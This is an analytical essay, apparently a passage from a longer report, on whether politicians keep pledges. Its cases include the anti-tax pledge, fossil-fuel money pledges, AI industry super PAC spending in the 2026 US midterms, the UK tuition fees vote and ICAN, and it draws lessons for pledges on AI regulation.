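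Too few Democrats signed the pledge for a statistical test, but some of their votes are informative. In 2004 the House voted on four bills that extended recent tax cuts or made them permanent. Two signers, both Democrats, voted against all four, including three that most of the other House Democrats who voted supported. Under Gale and Kelly's strict reading of the pledge, they should have opposed letting the cuts expire, so signing evidently did not bind them to that reading.

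Votes in state legislatures allow a comparison between signers and non-signers in the same party. When Nevada passed the largest tax increase in its history in 2015, nine of the ten Republican signers in the lower house voted against it, while 12 of the 15 Republicans who had not signed voted for it. Nevada Appeal's *Why the Taxpayer Protection Pledge has predictive power*, an opinion piece in favour of the pledge, argues that a signature predicts votes better than campaign speeches do. Brian Sandoval, the state's Republican governor, had declined to sign the pledge. He had told voters he supported lower taxes, but then worked hard for the increase.

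These figures rule out party as the explanation, but not a selection effect, since the Republicans most hostile to taxes were probably also the most willing to sign. That matters a great deal to an organiser hoping to change how politicians vote, though it may not matter to a voter choosing a candidate.

In Arkansas, signing the pledge predicted very little about how legislators voted on taxes. Conduit News (2019), which belongs to an anti-tax group, tracked seven tax bills in one session and found that 21 of the 23 legislators who had signed voted for at least two of them. The group chose which bills to count, and a different selection might have made the signers look better. Public attention may explain some of the contrast with Nevada, since voters are more likely to hear about the largest tax increase in their state's history than about one of seven smaller ones.

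None of these comparisons matches signers with non-signers who held the same views. *Tea and Sympathy* (2014) comes closest to separating the effect of ideology from the effect of signing, though it studies a different pledge. During the 2011 standoff, Tea Party activists asked members of Congress to sign the "Cut, Cap, and Balance Pledge" and reject any compromise that fell short of it. The early signers, who were highly conservative, opposed the compromise, but a number of less conservative members who signed later voted for it. This suggests that conviction mattered more than signing, although this pledge was written for a single crisis and no organiser had spent decades enforcing it.

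### What made the pledge enforceable

Norquist had five advantages that help to explain why so many Republicans fear breaking the pledge. AI campaigns have some of them.

| Condition | Anti-tax pledge | AI pledges |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no rule | No net tax increase | Missing from ControlAI's statements; possible in a promise to vote for a named bill |
| Frequent votes that test it | Budgets and tax bills every year | Rare; MPs have not yet voted on a superintelligence ban |
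| A permanent monitor | The same group since 1986 | ControlAI has staff and a public list, but few votes to monitor |
| Primary challengers | A real threat to Republicans | Possible in the United States; absent in Britain |
| A party that adopted it | Almost all congressional Republicans sign | Only small parties, such as the Greens and Plaid Cymru, have signed as a block at Westminster |

Organisers control a pledge's wording and monitoring. Money helps decide primaries, and American groups such as Public First Action have raised enough to make the threat of a primary challenge credible. In Britain, party members and officials choose candidates, so outside groups have little say.

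The number of votes on AI is harder to change. A Republican legislator who breaks the anti-tax pledge knows that another tax vote will soon remind people of the breach. An MP might face only one important vote on AI in a whole parliament, and a monitor can't build a reputation for punishing breaches if it has never had one to publicise.

Norquist also had his party's help, because a Republican president endorsed the pledge at its launch. By 2012 every candidate for the Republican presidential nomination except Jon Huntsman had signed, according to Americans for Tax Reform. Three years later, Jeb Bush made news by refusing to sign and dismissing the pledge as something "circulated by lobbying groups" (MPR News, 2015). Once nearly everyone in a party signs, a signature is little evidence of a politician's convictions, but refusing becomes politically damaging. Roger Niello, a California Republican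 who had not signed, lost a primary for the state senate in 2010. He told Williams that opponents use a missing signature to accuse a candidate of wanting to raise taxes. A backbencher who ignores ControlAI's email faces no comparable political damage.

AI campaigns have a further disadvantage that better organisation can't remove. Signers of the anti-tax pledge mostly have to block bills, which a minority can do. In 2004 they were two votes short of a House majority, but had enough votes to uphold a presidential veto of any tax increase. In California, where raising taxes took a two-thirds vote, a still smaller group could block an increase. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence need a majority to pass a new law, and someone in power willing to schedule the vote. The closest equivalent to Norquist's pledge would be a promise to vote against any bill that weakens an existing AI law.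 Even backbenchers could keep that promise, and a single recorded vote would reveal a breach.

### New facts and old promises

The main objection to a pledge this strict is that it prevents politicians from responding to events. Niello called it "a policy straitjacket". Ted Yoho, a conservative Republican elected to Congress from Florida in 2012, refused to sign because "it puts a handcuff on you", he told PBS NewsHour in *Norquist Anti-Tax Pledge Plays Starring Role in Fiscal Debate*.

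Mark Warner, the Democratic governor behind Virginia's 2004 tax increase, had campaigned on a promise not to raise taxes, then found that the state's finances were much worse than he had thought. He cut spending by $6 billion over two years, concluded that the deficits would continue anyway, and asked for a tax increase. To keep his promise, he would have had to cut further, whatever the effect on schools and roads.

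Defenders reply that politicians can always find an emergency to justify a tax increase. Americans for Tax Reform allows no exceptions, even for natural disasters, and tells signers to pay for a crisis by cutting spending elsewhere. It cites the budget deals of 1982 and 1990, in which Republican presidents accepted tax increases in return for larger spending cuts. The group argues that taxes went up but the cuts never happened. On this view, the pledge protects signers from such deals by preventing them from agreeing to the tax increase.

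The reply is reasonable, because exceptions are easy to abuse, but the history is more mixed than the group suggests. The 1990 deal included limits on spending, which Congress extended in 1993 and 1997. Gale and Kelly calculate that between 1992 and 2000 federal spending fell by 2.4% of GDP, after adjusting for the business cycle, while revenue rose. Signers also did not reliably cut spending instead of raising taxes. In 2003, 86% of the signers who voted supported a new Medicare drug benefit, the largest expansion of an entitlement programme in decades.

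The case for a rigid rule is weaker for AI than for tax. Recessions, wars and deficits recur, so Norquist could decide in 1986 that none of them would justify a tax increase. Nobody can list the developments in AI that a legislator will face over the next five years. Suppose a candidate promises to support a ban on training any model above a fixed amount of computing power. If developers then learn to build equally dangerous models with half as much, the candidate is committed to a limit that no longer works, and could be accused of breaking the pledge by supporting a better limit.

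Signers of the anti-tax pledge can exchange one tax for another of equal value. This works because both are measured in dollars, though Louisiana's legislators still found a way around the equal-value requirement. AI safeguards have no common unit, so a signer who wanted to replace a licensing system with compulsory testing could not prove that the two reduce risk by the same amount. The organiser would have to decide, as Norquist does, and legislators might reasonably object to an unelected campaigner ruling on how they should vote.

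An AI pledge could instead expire at the next election. The organiser could then revise the definitions before asking for new signatures, and signers would not have to defend a ten-year-old pledge about technology that no longer exists. But a reluctant signer, or a government that controls the timetable, could delay the vote until the pledge had lapsed.

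## Pledges to refuse an industry's money

A politician who pledges to refuse an industry's money can break that pledge in any week of a campaign, so a government can't postpone the test of it by delaying a vote. The pledge covers only fundraising, so a politician who refuses all oil company donations can still vote for every new pipeline without breaking it.

Outsiders can check this kind of pledge more easily than most. American federal campaigns must report the name and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200, and the Federal Election Commission publishes the reports. A journalist can compare these reports with the list of signers, without having to judge whether a complicated bill breaks the pledge, as Grover Norquist does for his anti-tax pledge.

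### The No Fossil Fuel Money pledge

In the main American example, candidates pledge to take no contributions over $200 from the executives, lobbyists or political action committees (PACs) of oil, gas and coal companies. A company's PAC collects money from the company's managers and shareholders and passes it on to candidates. No Fossil Fuel Money, the coalition behind the pledge, defines a fossil fuel company as one whose primary business is extracting, processing, distributing or selling these fuels. The pledge covers only executives named in a company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and only donations that the campaign knowingly accepts.

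These definitions make a breach easy to identify, but they leave gaps. An oil company's engineer can give $2,000, and so can the chief executive of a bank that lends to drillers. A privately owned oil company may not file with the SEC, so on a strict reading the pledge doesn't cover its executives. The version in No Fossil Fuel Money's *Tell Our Leaders* lists "front groups" instead of lobbyists, which is harder to apply because few groups would admit to being a front.

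Signers also promise to put families' health, the climate and democracy ahead of the industry's profits. That promise could apply to votes, but nobody could say with confidence which votes would break it.

*The Fossil Free Parliament pledge*, a British counterpart for MPs and peers, covers gifts, hospitality and trips as well as donations. British law caps candidates' campaign spending, so a free trip may tempt an MP more than a donation would. The pledge also covers more companies than the American one, because it applies to any company that gets more than 10% of its revenue from fossil fuels. A conglomerate that gets a fifth of its revenue from oil refining would fall under the British pledge but probably not the American one.

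The American pledge has gained signers over time. *Ask Leader Pelosi*, a petition apparently from late 2018, reports that 33 members of Congress and more than 1,200 officials and candidates at all levels had signed. No Fossil Fuel Money's *History of the Pledge* reports that the coalition had over 5,400 current signers at the start of the 2026 election cycle.

### A party rule and a presidential primary

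The Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the national party, adopted a similar rule in 2018 and kept it for two months. In June its executive committee voted unanimously to stop taking money from fossil fuel corporations, as Sierra Club's *When Fossil Fuel Money Talks, the DNC Listens* recounts. Christine Pelosi, a party activist, had sponsored the resolution. In August the DNC's chairman, Tom Perez, sponsored another, which welcomed donations from fossil fuel workers and from their "employers' political action committees". It passed 30 to 2, HuffPost reported. Pelosi tried to remove the words about employers but lost 28 to 4. A spokeswoman said, however, that the new resolution was "not a reversal", according to EcoWatch.

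Perez said the party did not punish workers "simply based on how they make ends meet", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *DNC reverses policy, accepts contributions from fossil fuel workers* (2018). But the June resolution covered only corporate PACs, so workers and their unions could still have donated (The Intercept, 2018). Perez had some reason for concern, because a separate proposal would have capped donations from the industry's employees. The committee could have addressed this concern by dropping the cap and keeping the ban on corporate PACs.

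Individual candidates found it harder to back out. Beto O'Rourke, a former congressman from Texas, had long refused money from PACs but accepted it from oil executives in his 2018 Senate campaign and the first weeks of his run for president. He signed the pledge on 1 May 2019 after weeks of criticism, according to The Texas Tribune's *Beto O'Rourke signs "No Fossil Fuel Money Pledge" after weeks of pressure* (2019). Local leaders of the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, had asked him to sign, and Common Dreams (2019) reported that he also returned executives' earlier donations. Unlike a legislator's vote, a donation can be reversed, so organisers can settle a breach without losing the signer.

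The coalition's history mentions one politician, probably O'Rourke, who broke the pledge and signed again only after repeated pressure at town hall meetings. The pressure worked partly because the candidates were competing for Democratic primary voters who cared about climate change. By the end of the primary season every candidate had signed.

Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, signed that December. The text in *Mike Bloomberg Takes No Fossil Fuel Pledge* (Bloomberg, 2019) has no $200 threshold, so it is stricter than the standard pledge. But Bloomberg was paying for his own campaign and didn't need donations. Once he and all his rivals had signed, voters could no longer use the pledge to choose between them.

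### Whether refusing money changes votes

No study appears to have tested whether signers vote differently because they signed. Signers in Congress are more favourable to climate laws than the average member, but they would be even if signing had no effect, because members who already favour those laws are more likely to sign. No Fossil Fuel Money's *Congressional Signers* includes Ilhan Omar, Jamie Raskin and Jan Schakowsky, all progressive Democrats whom oil companies had little reason to fund, so they probably gave up very little by signing.

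Refusing donations might still change some votes by changing whom a politician meets. Kalla and Broockman found that senior congressional officials are more willing to meet people they know to be donors, so a signer who stops taking oil executives' money may meet fewer of them and hear their arguments less often.

Even comparing each signer's votes on energy before and after signing would not show whether the pledge changed those votes, since a politician who signed after changing their mind about climate policy would have voted differently anyway. The most informative cases would be signers who gave up a lot of money, such as a Democrat from an oil-producing state.

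### Promises to refuse tech and AI money

Campaigners have adapted this kind of pledge to technology companies. The No Big Tech Money pledge has the same $200 threshold and covers donations from the corporate PACs, lobbyists and named executives of Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. It exempts ordinary employees, whose donations its organisers consider a weaker political signal. Breaches are easy to spot because the pledge covers only five companies. But the list omits OpenAI, Anthropic and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose leaders have been among the largest donors in the political fight over AI.

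The AI Pact grew out of the Political Integrity Project, a campaign against big donors that already had a similar pledge for candidates when its founders created the pact. Political Bytes (2026) reported that progressive Democrats rallied behind Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez when she made her narrower demand about AI money in March 2026.

A promise to refuse AI money, taken literally, would also cover money from companies that want regulation. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million to the group's super PAC network. A candidate who made the promise and then filled in Public First Action's questionnaire in the hope of support would look inconsistent, even if the campaign had received no money.

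Donors can also hide behind organisations that don't have to name them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises Public First Action for this, since its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, which earmarked its $20 million donation for purposes other than influencing federal elections. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network that favours light regulation, also obscured the source of some of its money by routing more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

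### Money a candidate cannot refuse

The largest sums go to outside groups rather than to candidates. Since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, companies and rich individuals have been able to spend without limit through super PACs. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and related non-profits before the 2026 midterms. Americans for Financial Reform's *Big tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections* explains that super PACs may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. They can still buy advertisements for or against any candidate.

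Val Hoyle, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, learned of Leading the Future's endorsement when the group announced it. One of its super PACs disclosed $275,555 in spending on her behalf that week. In Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*, her spokesperson first said she did not seek support from groups that "do not advance the common good". Shortly after Transformer asked Leading the Future for comment, Hoyle seemed to backtrack and said she refused to ignore industry. If she had signed a pledge against AI money, this spending would not have broken it, and she had no donation to return.

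A pledge could ask candidates to denounce such help, but Hoyle's case suggests that some would do it half-heartedly. Rival candidates can go further by agreeing on a penalty. In the 2012 Senate race in Massachusetts, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren agreed that whoever benefited from an outside group's advertisement would pay half its cost to a charity of the other's choice. This gave outside groups a reason not to advertise. However, a candidate who expects more outside help than their rival has little reason to make such an agreement.

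Opponents can also use an industry's support to embarrass a candidate. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants tighter control of technology companies, describes an example in *The AI Election* (2026). An advertisement attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican candidate in North Carolina, for having the support of an AI super PAC.

### The two networks in 2026

Leading the Future wants a single federal AI framework that overrides stricter state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. Public First Action's network opposes Leading the Future. Each network has one super PAC that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

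| | Leading the Future | Public First Action's network |
|---|---|---|
| Spending for or against candidates | $37.3 million | At least $26.4 million |
| Largest intervention | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15.0 million for Alex Bores |
| Backed candidates who had won primaries by July | 25 of 26 | 10 of 11 |

The figures for Leading the Future come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The figures for its opponents cover only the network's two party arms, and combine the totals to 1 December in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* and *Defending Our Values PAC*. The primary results come from CNBC, which also reported that Public First Action planned to spend in 50 to 60 races. By December, the group's party arms had spent money on only 16 candidates, and 57% of that money had gone to Bores.

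Both primary records look formidable, but a super PAC can raise its success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones:

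(74 + 10) ÷ (74 + 18) = 91%

10 ÷ 18 = 56%

Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. Roughly half its money had backed losers.

The AI networks did badly in competitive races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calculated that the side that AI and crypto super PACs backed had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election.

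These defeats don't show that voters were punishing candidates for being backed by AI money, because a Republican in a close race was likely to lose whoever paid for the advertisements. Democrats took both chambers of Congress that night, flipping at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those backed by the network that wants more regulation.

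### Alex Bores and the price of taking a stand

More than a third of the two networks' spending went on one Democratic primary, for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future set out to defeat Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the most advanced AI systems. A week before the vote, Bores argued in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026) that the race would show other politicians "whether AI can be checked at all".

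The attacks had begun months earlier, and some weren't about AI regulation. By January, Leading the Future's Democratic arm had spent about $446,000 on two advertisements. The second was about Bores's work with the data company Palantir, and City & State (2026) reported that he sent a cease-and-desist letter alleging that it made false statements. The super PAC continued its attacks. Public First Action's network and two smaller groups that want stronger AI safeguards defended him. A poll in May had him level with Micah Lasher, a fellow assembly member, but Lasher won in June and Bores came second.

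The industry spent over $8 million to keep one state legislator out of Congress, and he lost. A legislator considering an AI pledge could easily take this as a warning. The threat of such spending raises G in the rule G < V + S + C, because breaking a pledge to regulate AI may spare the signer a hostile campaign.

But almost twice as much AI money was spent for Bores as against him, so the race was a poor test of whether the industry can outspend its critics. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, which makes it hard to argue that voters rejected Bores for wanting regulation. Lasher had other advantages, including ties to the city's political establishment and support from Bloomberg's super PAC. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded from that week's primaries that challenging the industry wasn't proving "politically toxic".

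One defeat should change a politician's estimate of the danger only a little. Suppose they think it equally likely that the attacks had no effect, in which case Bores had a 55% chance of losing, or that they did serious damage and raised that chance to 75%. After the defeat, the probability that the attacks did serious damage is

0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.55) = 0.58.

The estimate has risen from 50% to 58%. A win for Bores would have changed it more, lowering it to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.45), or 36%.

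Politicians may not reason this way. One who remembers the $8 million and the result may decide to stay quiet about AI, and a super PAC that scares off ten other candidates has spent its money well even if it didn't change the outcome in New York. But Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Cautious legislators may avoid the subject while their constituents hear more about it.

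### How signers of the AI Pact fared

Nobody appears to have published a tally of how the AI Pact's signers did in November. The best-known signer, Dan Osborn, lost his race as an independent in Nebraska against the Republican incumbent, Pete Ricketts. Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million opposing Osborn. White attributes this to Ricketts' seat on the Senate Banking Committee, which matters to the cryptocurrency industry. On that account, the spending had little to do with Osborn's views on AI.

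Public First Action's Republican arm also spent $262,625 supporting Ricketts. The best-funded network campaigning for AI safeguards was therefore helping to defeat Osborn, even though he had signed the pact to regulate AI. It may have valued a Republican ally in the Senate more than another independent, or expected Ricketts to win.

His defeat is almost no evidence of whether signing helps or hurts a candidate, and a full list of results would not be much better. The other early signers were all Democrats, in a year when Democrats won seats they had not held for decades, so many would have done better than usual without signing. Osborn recalls agreeing completely as soon as AI came up, so the pact probably did not change his platform.

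Candidates who hadn't signed also talked about technology. Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which campaigns ran paid advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. In a comparison of the pact's signers with other Democrats, most candidates in both groups would therefore have talked about AI.

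The number of signers is also too small. If 15 candidates each have an even chance of winning, they will win 7.5 races on average, and luck alone will often move that figure by two in either direction. Suppose signing raised each candidate's chance from 50% to 55%, which would be a large effect for a pledge few voters have heard of. It would add

15 × 0.05 = 0.75 wins,

too few to tell apart from luck.

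AI may well have influenced some voters. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more named the cost of living and government corruption. Tomorrow Together, a PAC that supports candidates who favour regulating AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent money. As with Fairshake's record, these wins may reflect the PAC choosing races its candidates were already likely to win. Measuring the pact's own effect would take a randomised experiment like the Danish one on party pledges.

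## When party and office override a signature

A candidate who signs a pledge and wins a seat joins a parliamentary party whose leaders may oppose the pledge. Their pressure raises G in the rule G < V + S + C, because a signer who rebels may lose the leadership's goodwill and a chance at a job in government.

Ministers have the least freedom. Under the convention of collective responsibility, they may argue in private, but once the cabinet has agreed a position they must vote for it or resign, as the Institute for Government's *Collective responsibility* explains. Parliamentary private secretaries, the unpaid MPs who assist ministers, are not formally members of the government, but they lose their posts if they vote against it, according to the UK government's *Ministerial Code* (October 2025).

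Ministers and their aides form the "payroll vote". When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he appointed 61 aides, the most ever, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham's government formation*. With the 92 MPs who are ministers, that makes 153, or more than a third of the Labour MPs elected in 2024. Many of the others hope to join them. Resigning doesn't always end a career. Melanie Ward and Sally Jameson resigned as aides in May 2026 in opposition to Keir Starmer, and Burnham brought both back two months later. But they had opposed a leader who was about to lose office, and few rebels can count on that.

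### The student fees pledge

In November 2009 Britain's Labour government, with the Conservatives' agreement, asked Lord Browne, a former head of BP, to review how England paid for its universities. When ministers refused the National Union of Students (NUS) a seat on the panel, the union instead asked candidates in the May 2010 election to promise to "vote against any increase in tuition fees during the next Parliament" and to press for a fairer alternative. Aaron Porter, the union's president in 2010/11, recalls in *TEN YEARS ON* (2020) that more than 1,000 signed, including every Liberal Democrat candidate, about half of Labour's and a handful of Conservatives.

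The first half of the pledge is very easy to check. It requires the signer to act by the end of the parliament, and the official record would show any breach.

Senior Liberal Democrats had little wish to keep the pledge. For *Unaware of voters' preferences*, Christopher Butler interviewed more than a dozen people involved in the decision. He found that Nick Clegg, the party leader, and other senior MPs had tried to drop the party's opposition to fees before the election because they thought abolition would do little for poorer students, but a party committee had made them keep abolition as an aspiration. They did almost no research into who had voted for them, and reassured themselves that Labour had reversed its own position on fees in 2003 and won the next election. So C, the cost in conviction, was low for senior MPs, and they underestimated V, the punishment from voters.

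No party won a majority in 2010, and the 57 Liberal Democrat MPs formed a coalition with the Conservatives. Under rules the UK government published, the two parties agreed to apply the same whip to their members unless both accepted an exception. Tuition fees were one exception, and the coalition agreement, which Lib Dem Voice reproduced, allowed Liberal Democrat MPs to abstain if they could not accept the government's response to the Browne review.

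Abstaining would still have broken a promise to vote against. It would also have let the increase through, although Porter believed at the time that it would not. When the Commons voted, 297 Conservatives supported the higher cap, and 283 MPs who were not Liberal Democrats opposed it (both figures include tellers, the MPs who count the votes). If the other votes had stayed the same, the government's majority would have been

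297 − 283 = 14 if every Liberal Democrat had abstained

297 − (283 + 57) = −43 if every Liberal Democrat had kept the pledge.

The exemption therefore gave Liberal Democrats a way to avoid supporting the increase without giving them a way to stop it.

The coalition had meanwhile made the promise more expensive to keep by cutting the university teaching budget by 80%, which left universities facing a funding crisis without new income. Liberal Democrats could sincerely argue that the choice had changed since April, but their party had accepted the cuts that changed it.

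### The vote of December 2010

The government proposed to raise the maximum fee from £3,290 to £9,000 a year. The minister in charge was Vince Cable, a Liberal Democrat who had signed the pledge that spring. Two weeks before the vote, journalists repeatedly asked the prime minister's spokesman whether Liberal Democrat ministers could abstain. He answered that there was collective responsibility but also a coalition agreement (UK government, *Number 10 Press Briefing*, 2010). Ministers may therefore have had a way to abstain without resigning.

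The party's leaders hoped that all 57 MPs would abstain together. The plan failed, according to the BBC's *Tuition fees*, partly because two former leaders, Charles Kennedy and Menzies Campbell, were expected to vote against the increase. Some colleagues feared that abstaining would look bad by comparison. On 9 December the increase passed by 323 votes to 302. Isaby (2010) sorted the Liberal Democrats by the posts they held.

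| Liberal Democrat MPs | For | Against | Abstained or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 ministers and whips | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 parliamentary private secretaries | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 36 backbenchers | 8 | 21 | 7 |

The backbenchers include Jenny Willott and Mike Crockart, who resigned as aides so they could vote against. The one minister who did not vote was at a climate summit in Mexico.

Because all 57 had signed, the signature can't explain why they split. Office very nearly can. If the 21 MPs with government jobs had divided as the backbenchers did, about five would have voted for the increase and 12 against. The totals, including tellers, would have been

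325 − 15 = 310 for

304 + 12 = 316 against,

and the government would have lost. This overstates what office did, because Clegg chose ministers from among senior MPs who already disliked the policy. Selection works here in the opposite direction from usual: the signers with the least conviction were the ones who got the jobs. Porter, who met about 35 of the MPs, thought most cared more about preserving the coalition than about their promise, and believed that hints of future ministerial posts had won over some of the others.

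Voters also had some influence. Of the MPs for the seven seats with many students that the party would lose in 2015, four voted against the increase and two abstained. The BBC's list of votes shows that only Ed Davey, then a junior minister and the MP for Kingston and Surbiton, voted for it. The Independent's *Revenge will be served cold at the ballot box* overlooks Davey when it claims that Clegg was the only Liberal Democrat with a university seat to support the increase.

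The revolt was the largest in the party's history. tutor2u's *Rebels, rebels. The party’s a mess. AS Politics update* quotes the political scientist Philip Cowley, who compared it to a rebellion by 147 MPs in a party seven times the size. The pledge probably contributed, because it made abstention embarrassing and gave backbenchers a public reason to defy their leaders. But the party had also opposed fees in its manifesto, and some of the 21 rebels would surely have defied their leaders without signing anything.

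Signing made no visible difference to how Labour MPs voted. Only about half of Labour's candidates had signed, yet all 253 Labour MPs who took part voted against the increase. Their new leader, Ed Miliband, also opposed it, so both signers and non-signers could follow the whip.

### What the broken promise cost in 2015

At the next election the Liberal Democrats fell from 23% of the vote to 7.9%, and from 57 seats to eight. If voters had been punishing individuals for breaking their word, the MPs who kept it should have done much better. Hillman (2015), in *Students and the 2015 general election*, compared those who stood again in England. (Nick Hillman had been a government special adviser during the fees debate, but anyone can check the votes.)

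| Vote on fees in 2010 | MPs standing again | Average fall in vote share | Kept their seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 11 | 13.4 points | 3 |
| Abstained | 5 | 17.6 points | 0 |
| For | 17 | 14.6 points | 3 |

On these averages, MPs who kept the promise lost 1.2 points less than those who voted for the increase, and 4.2 points less than those who abstained. The abstainers' figure is so high only because of Bristol West, where the Greens surged and the Liberal Democrat vote fell by 29.2 points. Without that seat, the abstainers' average is

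(5 × 17.6 − 29.2) ÷ 4 = 14.7 points,

almost the same as for MPs who voted for the increase. Julian Huppert in Cambridge, who signed the pledge twice and kept it, lost only 4.3 points but still lost his seat. John Leech in Manchester Withington kept it too, and lost 20.7.

The comparison may understate the reward for keeping the pledge, because rebels were more common in student seats, where voting for higher fees might have lost them even more votes. But the gap is small compared with other differences between candidates. Johnson and Middleton (2016), in *Junior coalition parties in the British context*, found that the party's vote fell by 21.8 points where its MP retired and 14.3 where the MP stood again. An MP's personal following seems to have been worth several times as many votes as keeping the pledge.

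Polls had suggested a much harsher outcome. In NUS's *PARENTS SAY MPS WHO BROKE TUITON FEES PLEDGE SHOULD NOT STAND FOR*, 62% of parents with children aged 18 or under said they would not vote for an MP who had broken the pledge. The union also ran a campaign called "Liar, Liar" against MPs who had broken it. By 2015, however, most of the students of 2010 had graduated, and voters angry with the Liberal Democrats could punish the party without checking how its local MP had voted.

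This weakens the incentive to keep a promise, because when voters blame the whole party, a rebel suffers nearly as much as a loyalist. A rebel may also get no credit from the other side. Lee Scott, a Conservative, resigned as a ministerial aide so that he could abstain on tuition fees, and in 2015 he lost his seat by 589 votes to Wes Streeting, a former NUS president.

Much of the party's collapse would probably have happened without the broken pledge. Shortly before the fees vote, Lord Ashcroft, a Conservative peer who commissions polls, wrote, citing recent polls, that the Liberal Democrats had already lost at least half their support because of the coalition. Half of 23% is 11.5 points, about three-quarters of what the party eventually lost. Some of that early fall may itself have been about fees, since ministers had spent weeks publicly deciding whether to break their word. But Johnson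 and Middleton point out that junior coalition partners in other countries also tend to struggle at the next election. They found that voters in 2015 doubted the party's competence and influence as well as its honesty.

Liberal Democrats disagree about whether the party could have limited the damage. One MP told Cole (2025), in *Liberalism in power*, that the result was predictable from the day the party agreed to enter government. Others thought a better strategy could have helped. Most plausibly, joining the Conservatives did most of the harm, and the fees vote gave former supporters their clearest reason for distrust. Clegg apologised in 2012. No election has tested how the party would have fared if it had joined the coalition and kept the pledge.

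### A pledge that reached the prime minister

The parliamentary pledge of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) is more like the AI statements. It also concerns a technology that could kill on a vast scale, and calls for an international prohibition that no legislator can deliver alone. The pledge supports the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the UN adopted in 2017. Signers promise to "work for the signature and ratification of this landmark treaty by our respective countries". According to ICAN, more than 1,600 elected officials around the world had signed the pledge by 2024.

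In Australia the campaign has had wide support within the Labor party. Anthony Albanese, a long-standing supporter of disarmament, signed the pledge. Chris Bowen and Tony Burke, who became ministers in his government, are on an earlier list of signatories from ICAN Australia. Before the 2022 election, Labor promised to sign and ratify the treaty in government. Labor won, Albanese became prime minister, and ICAN reported that most of the new government's elected members had signed the pledge. Two dozen unions and several of the party's state branches also backed the treaty.

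The new government sent Susan Templeman, another signer, to lead an observer delegation at the treaty's first meeting. Four years later Australia had still not joined. In ICAN Australia's *Across party lines, parliamentarians unite on Nuclear Weapon Ban Treaty* (2026), Labor, Green and independent members of parliament called on Albanese's government to sign. His own name was still on the campaign's list, one of 115 from the federal parliament, just over half its members.

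The most likely obstacle is Australia's alliance with the United States. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* reports that every nuclear-armed state boycotted the treaty negotiations, as did most of NATO and many other American allies. No party whip was forcing Albanese's decision, but as prime minister he would have to answer for any damage to the alliance, unlike an opposition MP who signs a pledge.

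Albanese has not clearly broken his promise. He undertook to "work for" ratification, with no deadline, and sending an observer could count as work. ICAN itself welcomed that decision as a step towards joining. The pledge may have made the difference between sending someone and staying away, though a prime minister with his history might have sent an observer anyway. The Liberal Democrats had no such latitude, because their government could not raise fees without a vote that exposed the broken pledge, whereas a government can decline to sign a treaty without holding a vote.

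Signers who back a prohibition on superintelligence would be in much the same position. ControlAI's Canadian statement calls for international negotiations, sets no deadline and depends on the agreement of more powerful countries. A signer who became Canada's prime minister could support the goal and attend the relevant meetings for years without anyone being able to show that they had broken a promise.

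### When MPs defied the whip

The People's Pledge, a British campaign for a referendum on EU membership, seems at first to show the opposite. It began in March 2011 and signed up 87 MPs in about a year. lgonza notes that 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's whip in October 2011 to vote for a referendum.

The timing is consistent with the pledge binding MPs, but the pledge can't explain most of the revolt. The 87 signatories came from more than one party and some may have signed after the vote, so many of the 81 rebels had probably not signed. Conservative MPs had also been rebelling over Europe before the campaign existed. The BBC reported that 37 of them voted against the government on the EU budget in 2010. In the coalition's first seven months, government MPs rebelled in 84 of 160 votes, according to research by Cowley and Mark Stuart in The Independent's *Government faced with the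 most rebellious Parliament since 1945*. Signing a pledge for a referendum was easy for an MP who already habitually defied the whips over Europe.

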